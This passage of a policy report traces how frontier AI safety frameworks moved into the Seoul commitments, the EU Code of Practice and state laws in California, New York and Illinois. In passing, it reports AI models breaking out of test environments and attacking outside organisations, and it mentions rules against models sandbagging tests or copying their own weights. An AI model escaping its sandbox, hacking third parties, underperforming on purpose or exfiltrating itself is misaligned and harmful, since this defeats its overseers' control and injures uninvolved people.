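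Parts of the Seoul text are copied from earlier documents. Its definition of frontier AI is the British guide's 25-word definition with "or systems" added and "today's" changed to "the". The Seoul preamble also repeats the eight White House commitments from July 2023, in the same order and largely the same words, including "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

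The eight numbered paragraphs on thresholds are mostly new wording. Their content is close to the British guide, with these changes:

| Part | Seoul commitments | Change from the British guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | None, only "severe risks" | Dropped |
| Trigger level | Thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, with specific examples | Kept |
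| Test | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Altered: weaker |
| Tied safeguard | An explanation of how the company will choose and apply safeguards | Altered: weaker |
| Halt condition | No development or deployment at all if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Altered: stronger |
| Who sets the level | The company, with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate" | Kept |
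| Who checks | The company, which must explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | Altered: weaker |

The halt condition is the most surprising result, because the British government had asked companies only to prepare for a pause, and at Seoul they promised one. The Seoul text also omits the exceptions in the earlier documents. METR's proposal let a developer continue in some scenarios if its rivals' scaling created unacceptable risks, provided that it had exhausted the alternatives and said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state.

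Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, which weakens the promise. A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. One company's threshold could be a skill level in biology and another's a probability of mass harm, which would make them very hard to compare. The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, as long as they published their reasons.

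The disclosure commitment is similarly open-ended, since companies must share more detailed information that they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes what that might include, such as the computing cluster's location, power source and security arrangements, and how many weeks outside evaluators will have. These suggestions are sensible, but no signatory agreed to any of them at Seoul.

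Governments did intend to do some of this work themselves. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. But the companies' pledge did not depend on those thresholds.

The Seoul text's approach to thresholds is also a case of emulation, and the British guide is its most likely model. The British government helped run both summits, and the two documents define frontier AI almost identically. The commitments as a whole are a hybrid of the guide, the White House list and existing company practice.

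The strongest rival explanation is that the companies supplied the threshold paragraphs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks with thresholds by the time of the summit, and all signed the commitments. The Seoul text uses the risk that remains after safeguards to judge models, as the British guide does, but so did OpenAI's first framework. The copied definition shows that somebody worked from the guide, but not who wrote the paragraphs that follow it. Determining that would require the drafts that circulated between the two governments and the companies.

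### Did the pledge produce the frameworks?

In August 2024, METR presented the three existing frameworks as expanding on the "high-level objectives" of the Seoul commitments. This reasonably describes their content, but all three predate the commitments. The UK government acknowledged this when it announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

The other thirteen original signatories are a better test. By March 2025, seven of them had published a framework that METR included in its survey: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The survey included no framework from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. It also covered Magic and NVIDIA, which signed later.

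The timing is good evidence that the pledge had an effect. Naver published its framework in June 2024, but the other six published theirs in February 2025, the month of the French summit. Six companies would probably not have chosen the same month without a common deadline.

The frameworks might have existed even without the Seoul pledge. The EU was drafting its Code of Practice at the time, and some companies may have wanted a document ready for it. It is hard to compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, because most of the leading Western developers signed. The pledge most likely sped up some frameworks and led to others that would not otherwise have been written, probably including those of companies that had shown little interest in the idea before.

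Not all the concepts returned to company policy intact. Every company in METR's survey had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But in March 2025 five of the frameworks had no condition for halting development, so they left out at least part of the strongest promise in the Seoul text. The three frameworks without capability thresholds did not necessarily breach the commitments, which allow other kinds of threshold.

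Anthropic's later changes raise the same problem. Its current policy makes a halt depend partly on whether competitors are close behind, which is hard to reconcile with the unconditional wording it accepted at Seoul. Anthropic published its reasons and can cite the clause that lets approaches evolve. But if that clause covers the halt condition, a signatory can withdraw the most demanding commitment as long as it explains why.

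### Whose terms were they?

In 2023, some critics thought the British government had accepted the industry's view of the problem. During the week of the Bletchley summit, Stilgoe argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that companies' framing "can't just be imported into policy". The people who build AI have reasons to postpone a proper assessment of its risks, and may be badly placed to make one. Stilgoe also objected that many risks depend on how widely people use a technology. Facebook posed very different risks with billions of users than it did in a Harvard dormitory. Testing one model's capabilities before release could easily miss such harms.

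Much in the guide supports this criticism. The government showed the companies the text in advance, let them set their own thresholds and described them as "best placed" to decide which practices applied. When Rishi Sunak, prime minister at the time, later took an advisory role at Anthropic, the committee that reviews former ministers' jobs noted in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that his government had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial" to such a company. The committee raised this as a consideration about the appointment, and it is not evidence about who shaped the guide.

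The criticism is less convincing about where the idea came from. The nonprofit METR developed it. In a paragraph revised the day before the guide came out, METR stressed that such policies were not designed for policymakers and were no substitute for regulation. It also expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers would impose on themselves. The government adopted the proposal's structure but did not set those higher standards.

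Donelan told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) that the government had "secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies". Three of the nine areas in the government's request went beyond the White House commitments, but publishing a response was a modest concession. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the week of the summit, considered most of the requests fine but none of the companies' policies close to adequate. It also criticised the government for not asking for independent risk assessments.

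The government obtained much more at Seoul. Thirteen of the sixteen signatories had no framework of the kind METR counts, and they agreed to write one by a deadline and promised to stop in extreme cases. They would have had little reason to do that if the governments had only been endorsing existing practice. But the companies kept control of the thresholds, so they could largely determine how much the promise would restrict them.

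### British law since the summits

In the same Commons debate, Matt Rodda, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked how the government would bring a new company into a voluntary scheme and what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Donelan replied that a law would take about a year to prepare, while the next models would arrive within six months. She accepted that "we will eventually have to legislate", but wanted to understand the risks first.

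Labour, which had called for binding rules on the most powerful models, came to power in July 2024 and said it would seek to legislate. By January 2026, Parliament had still passed no law requiring frontier developers to publish a framework, set thresholds or halt. That month, the technology and business secretaries wrote to existing regulators about AI and economic growth (Kendall and Kyle, 2026). Their letter was published in the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, which explains that 19 regulators, in sectors such as life sciences, finance and law, are each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on it every year. This continues the approach of regulating AI where people use it and does not address Rodda's questions about the companies that build the models.

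## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to halt development or deployment in extreme cases, but no regulator could enforce these promises. The European Union has since given similar promises some legal backing. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice whose Safety and Security chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to set capability thresholds, test their models, and tie safeguards to the thresholds. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect the legal duties underlying the Code. The drafters combined ideas from frontier safety frameworks with the EU's existing rules for products such as medical devices.

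### A voluntary code and a binding law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 55 sets extra duties for models with *systemic risk*, roughly a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

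The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code supplies it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while other developers have to show it some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories also get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. They do not get immunity, and the official text, the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), states at the outset that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

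The safety chapter concerns only a few companies. Its chairs assumed when writing it that 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than compute.

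### What signatories promise

The first of the chapter's ten commitments is to write a Safety and Security Framework. Developers must cover four specified risks in it:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

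For each specified risk, the developer defines *systemic risk tiers*, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Suppose a developer sets two tiers for cyberattacks. A model at tier 1 can help a beginner exploit known software flaws, and a model at tier 2 can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems by itself. If the developer's best model is at tier 1, the developer has to describe the safeguards it would need at tier 2 and estimate when it will have a model at that tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the developer must give its reasons. The developer also chooses *trigger points*, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a new group of users, for running lighter tests along the way.

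Before release, the developer fully assesses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin in case the tests understate the model's abilities or people find ways around the safeguards. Independent evaluators must normally take part. A developer can go ahead without them if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before it proceeds with development, release or use.

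The company decides what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify each decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also report serious incidents involving its model within a fixed time of learning about the model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
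| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

### Company concepts and product law

The grid compares the Code with the twelve frameworks in METR's March 2025 survey. Developers had published these frameworks before the Commission issued the Code's final text.

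| Part | Developer frameworks | EU Code | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | Most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Four specified risks, plus any others the developer finds | Altered: broader |
| Trigger level | Capability thresholds, in nine of the twelve | Measurable capability tiers, with at least one not yet reached | Kept |
| Test | Dangerous-capability evaluations, on a schedule the company chooses | Light tests at trigger points and a full assessment before release | Kept |
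| Tied safeguard | Safeguards for each threshold | Safeguards for each tier | Kept |
| Halt condition | Eight halt deployment and seven halt development | No development, release or use until the risks are acceptable, and withdrawal or recall if necessary | Altered: stronger |
| Who sets the level | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | Kept |
| Who checks | The company, sometimes with outside help | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators | Replaced |

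The level, the test and the safeguard match the developers' frameworks, but the forecasts have no counterpart among METR's nine common elements. The Code also requires developers to do more with their test results. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies typically only compare the results with a capability threshold, while signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

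The regulator's role and much of the vocabulary come from EU product-safety law. Manufacturers "place" products "on the market", monitor them afterwards, and withdraw or recall them if they prove dangerous. Signatories do the same with models, and keep technical documentation for ten years after release, as the Act already requires for high-risk AI systems.

The incident deadlines are the Code's clearest borrowing from European law. The Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has the same three deadlines, though its two-day limit applies to serious public health threats. The Code repeats the Act's deadlines and much of its wording, and adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. METR's list of common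 elements includes nothing similar.

One security definition comes from RAND, an American research organisation, rather than from companies or product law. Developers must protect their models against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND used the same figures, in dollars, in a 2024 report on securing model weights, which the drafters cite elsewhere in the chapter. A company framework with the same figures could also have taken them from RAND.

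In practice, developers generally publish their frameworks in full. Under the Code, they give the AI Office an unredacted copy but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. Three working groups, chaired by the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote the safety chapter. Two vice-chairs had links to the British work of 2023. Markus Anderljung was lead author on the paper about frontier regulation that the British guide cites, and Nitarshan Rajkumar had advised the British technology secretary and helped set up the country's AI Safety Institute. Developers, civil society groups and outside experts commented during several rounds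 of drafting.

The Code of Practice does not name any company's framework as a source, but it acknowledges industry practice by defining "best practice" as whatever the developers of these models accept as the best way to manage the risks. It also says that the four specified risks were chosen by "taking into account international approaches".

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. In the final text, automated research appears under loss of control, and discrimination is only one of many examples for developers to consider when they look for additional risks. CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, objected when the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. The changes brought the required list closer to the companies' own priorities, although the drafters kept harmful manipulation,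 which OpenAI had dropped from its framework in April 2025.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version had 10. The count is a poor measure of how demanding the Code is, because the drafters were trying to simplify its structure and may have merged some commitments.

A more significant change is that the final Code does not require a tier called the "unacceptable systemic risk tier". An early template from METR includes sample wording for one, and LexisNexis described a draft in which developers would sort risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. This was close to the Seoul commitments, which define thresholds by "intolerable" risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept".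 Developers can now put off some of that decision, though they must still explain in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable.

A week before the Code was published, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main duties. The Commission refused at the time, and Mistral later signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act.

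The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Nine of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments have accepted the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

### Will the Code shape practice outside Europe?

Through the "Brussels effect", other governments may adopt EU rules, or companies may follow them worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. There is little sign so far that other governments are adopting them. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

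Researchers disagree about whether AI developers will apply EU rules in other markets. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that AI rules are easier to confine to one market than the EU's data-protection rules were. Companies had to rebuild their data systems to meet the data-protection rules, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere but supply full risk documentation in Europe and much less in other markets. Christoph allows that frontier models may be an exception, since EU rules could eventually require changes to the models themselves. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures already apply to the model, and that customising it for each market would be too expensive.

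Both are partly right, because some of the Code's measures are easier than others for a company to limit to Europe. Security for model weights is hard to limit, since a thief who steals them in one country can use them anywhere. A decision to stop training is also hard to limit to Europe. Reports to the AI Office affect only Europe. Filters on what users ask and what a model answers are also easy to vary. Anthropic already sets them differently for Fable and Mythos, and could also vary them by country.

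Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its global framework in September 2025, two months after the Code required signatories to cover this risk. The timing suggests the Code had some influence, but DeepMind may have been planning the change anyway. In November, METR (2025) updated a template that draws mainly on the Code, and to a lesser extent on company policies and California's SB 53, so a developer could use one document for several regimes.

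After signing the Code, Anthropic made its halt condition depend on its competitors, an exception the Code does not include. If EU rules automatically became a company's global standard, Anthropic would have had little room to make that change.

The Code may have more influence as a standard for judging developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the Code's measures with the policies of eight developers, including three Chinese companies and Meta, which refused to sign. Soon after the Code was published, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that its safety and security chapter might indicate the norms that would shape global expectations of frontier developers. Outsiders can criticise a company for falling short of those norms even where EU law does not apply, but they cannot make it comply.

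Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues also summarise, doubts that the EU can constrain frontier developers at all, because enforcing the Act against them is politically fragile. If the Commission rarely enforces the rules in Europe, companies will have even less reason to follow them elsewhere.

### The first enforcement cases

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

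The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's previous approach as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to be prepared.

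Two incidents during the summer have become the Code's first serious test. OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A Claude model from Anthropic reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). If so, the regulator got no early warning of that breach through the Code's incident reports.

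Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). By November, the Commission was asking for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Civil society groups were meanwhile urging EU leaders to enforce the Code fully, pointing out that its most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

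On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The legal difficulty comes from combining two kinds of rule. Product-safety law mainly covers what companies put on the market, whereas frontier safety frameworks also cover models that companies are still training or testing. The Code follows the frameworks by having signatories promise to manage risks throughout development. But the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right,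 the promises about development will be largely voluntary, even for signatories.

### A hybrid with two sets of sources

The safety chapter is a case of *hybridization*. It keeps the core of a capability threshold, which could have reached it from earlier work through its vice-chairs and the developers who commented on drafts. The European additions, which clearly come from the AI Act and older product law, change how the threshold works because a regulator can now demand the evidence behind a company's decision and restrict the model's sale.

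The main alternative explanation is that the drafters arrived at the same structure through ordinary risk management. In many industries, companies identify risks, analyse them, decide which are acceptable and reduce the rest. Article 55 already required evaluation and mitigation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the Code's rules on who manages risk within a company reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Zhang and colleagues describe governments as "independently reaching similar conclusions", but did not test for borrowing.

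This alternative explains the order of the steps well, but not some of the details. Ordinary risk management would not lead drafters to define tiers by what a model can do, to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests, or to plan for a model that copies its own weights elsewhere. Frontier developers and the researchers around them were already discussing all three, so the drafters probably borrowed from them.

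It is much less clear whether the threshold came directly from company frameworks, from METR or from the Seoul commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international texts, attributes the growing agreement on safety frameworks to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". The "unacceptable" tiers in the earlier draft suggest that it came from the Seoul commitments, but the companies had also accepted that wording. The comments developers submitted on each draft would be the best evidence of what they contributed.

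## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California became the first American state to require frontier safety frameworks when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. New York enacted a similar law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. California's legislators took a practice from AI companies but wrote nearly all of the text themselves. New York's legislators then replaced most of a bill they had already passed with the wording of California's law, including all twelve of that law's definitions.

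### The vetoed bill behind SB 53

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to write and follow a "safety and security protocol" and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

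According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules based on more evidence about where AI was heading and set up a working group to advise on them. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government gets ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces SB 53's design to this report, which the legislature also cited in the law's opening findings. Some of what California took from the companies may therefore have come through the working group.

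In California, outside groups often propose bills and act as their official sponsors. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three sponsors, all advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. It lists no developers, although Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

SB 53 leaves out many of SB 1047's stricter duties, including yearly audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. It does keep CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing cluster that was already in the SB 1047 drafts on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. Several of the missing duties have since reappeared:

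| In SB 1047 | In SB 53 | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped | In New York's bill of June 2025, but not in the final law |
| Yearly outside audit | Dropped | In the Illinois law, from 2028 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, with the same 24-hour rule |
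| Ability to shut a model down fully | Dropped | In California's proposals of November 2026 |
| CalCompute | Kept | Renamed "ILCompute" in an Illinois bill |

### From company practice to legal duty

SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. If a developer breaks its framework, California's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Before the law, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked bad publicity.

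In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already established publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice" (copy held by the policy database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). It complained only that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The findings acknowledge the idea's origin in industry much more plainly than the British guide or the EU Code does, though they name neither a particular company nor METR.

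The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address. These clearly include five of METR's nine common elements: capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, accountability and updates. The legislature left out conditions for halting development, methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities, and the timing of evaluations. It added outside assessors, incident response, the use of national and international standards, and the risks from a company's internal use of its models.

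The capability threshold lost more than the published framework did:

| Part | SB 53 | Change from developers' frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named capability | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model acting without supervision; evading human control | Altered |
| Trigger level | "Thresholds" that the developer defines, with no required level of detail | Altered: weaker |
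| Test | Assessments, by a method the developer chooses | Kept |
| Tied safeguard | Mitigations based on the results of the assessments | Kept |
| Halt condition | Only a review before deployment or extensive internal use | Dropped |
| Who sets the level | The developer | Kept |
| Who checks | The Attorney General, who can sue; the developer must also describe its use of outside assessors | Replaced |

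The California legislature did set one threshold itself, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, so a developer that planned only for harms on that scale would miss many of the risks that its Californian framework has to cover.

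Very little company wording survives in the law, but one phrase may come from Anthropic. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. In 2023, Anthropic announced its first policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols" for managing risk, and SB 1047 used the phrase before SB 53 did. The match suggests borrowing, but the phrase is short, and "technical and organisational measures" is a standard expression in European data-protection law.

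For the published framework as a whole, SB 53 is a case of *hybridization* because it combines a company practice with ordinary state enforcement, which changes how the practice works. The main alternative explanation is that California adapted the safety plans that governments already require from other dangerous industries. Those plans may have made the idea easier to accept, but the legislature's findings make independent convergence very unlikely.

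The capability threshold is closer to *label transfer*, because an outsider could not always tell whether a model had reached a threshold that met the law's requirements. The term still has meaning in practice, because most large developers already had specific thresholds in their frameworks and the law requires them to comply with whatever they publish.

### New York replaces its own bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments for the legislature to pass the following year. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, Hochul signed them on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

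The amendments replaced the entire article that the June bill would have added to state law. The table compares the June definitions, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with California's. The amended New York definitions are all the same as California's.

| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| *Frontier model*: trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications | More than 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost of over $100 million, or a smaller model trained from such a model for over $5 million |
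| *Large frontier developer*: revenue of over $500 million a year | "Large developer": over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
| *Catastrophic risk*: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Critical harm": 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion |
| *Critical safety incident*: mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm | "Safety incident": also escapes, thefts and unrequested autonomous behaviour that show an increased risk of critical harm |
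| *Frontier AI framework*: protocols for managing catastrophic risk | "Safety and security protocol": much the same, but with testing procedures described in detail |
| *Deploy*: make a model available to others | Use a model or make it available to others |
| *Artificial intelligence model*: a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | A system that uses AI techniques to produce outputs |
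| *Model weight*: a parameter "in a frontier model" | A parameter "in an artificial intelligence model" |
| *Affiliate*, *foundation model*, *frontier developer*, *property* | Not defined |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats twelve definitions from California's law word for word, except for cross-references, list punctuation and the way numbers are written. The definition of catastrophic risk alone is nearly 200 words long.

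The June bill and SB 53 have four defined terms in common. To show the size of the change, the scores below measure the Jaccard similarity between each pair of definitions. They compare three-word phrases, leaving out punctuation, paragraph labels and cross-references. For "model weight", SB 53 has 20 such phrases and the June bill has 21. They share 16, so the score is 16 ÷ (20 + 21 − 16), or 0.64.

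| Definition, compared with SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended | Illinois law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence model | 0 | 1.00 | Not defined |
| Deploy | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Frontier model | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model weight | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.64 is more likely to come from both bills drawing on SB 1047 than from New York's drafters reading drafts of SB 53 in June. The June bill also shares SB 1047's terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", its $100 million cost threshold, and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York's first text seems to have come largely from SB 1047, which California had rejected, and its second largely from SB 53, which California accepted.

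New York's amended law covers all ten of California's framework subjects. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one, while California asks how they "approach" it. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks "handles" may put slightly more emphasis on what a company actually does, but that the difference may have no practical effect.

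The governor's changes weakened the June bill. They removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But the final law covers somewhat smaller disasters, requires a transparency report for each new model, and makes developers address risks from internal use.

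New York kept some of its own text, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an exemption for university research. Unlike California, it also requires large developers to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The department can also make rules under the Act. If it used that power to require specific capability thresholds, New York's law could become stricter than California's without another vote in the legislature.

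These additions do not change how a framework or a capability threshold works, so both count as *copying*. Hochul and the legislature settled the changes before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they could not have copied California's law because it had proved effective. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. A company operating in both states saves money if the rules match. The copying could reflect economic competition between states, or simply successful lobbying.

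### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, describes it as based on the Californian and New York legislation. The text supports this, since the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats nine of the twelve definitions and all ten framework subjects in SB 53 almost word for word. It adds "researching" to the exceptions in the definition of "deploy" and shortens the definition of "frontier developer". It also uses a definition of AI from an existing Illinois law on digital likenesses instead of defining an AI model.

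Earlier Illinois bills borrowed even more plainly from California. The *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) would have created a law with the same title as California's and a cloud-computing project called ILCompute. Another bill repeats some of SB 53's findings, with "General Assembly" in place of "Legislature".

A third bill drew on the same company practice, but under it, publishing a framework would have reduced a developer's legal risk instead of adding to its duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

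The enacted Illinois law takes its 72-hour deadline and ownership statement from New York's law, and it defines "person" with almost the same list of organisations. New York's list includes "business trust", which appears in the Illinois list as "business, trust". This looks like a copying mistake, though the comma could have come from another text.

The most important addition is a yearly audit, which starts in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Auditors must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

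The Illinois law's audit requirement was new in American law, but SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would also have required annual audits. Like the Illinois law, it would have had auditors assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. The Illinois law is therefore a hybrid of SB 1047 and the laws of California and New York.

Auditors under Illinois SB 315 will check whether a developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, but they do not have to judge whether the framework is any good. A company with vague thresholds could therefore pass more easily than one with precise thresholds, because it would have fewer specific commitments it could break. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) somewhat overstates the change when it describes the audit as a move from documenting how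 companies manage risk to proving that their processes work.

### Why "inspired" is too weak

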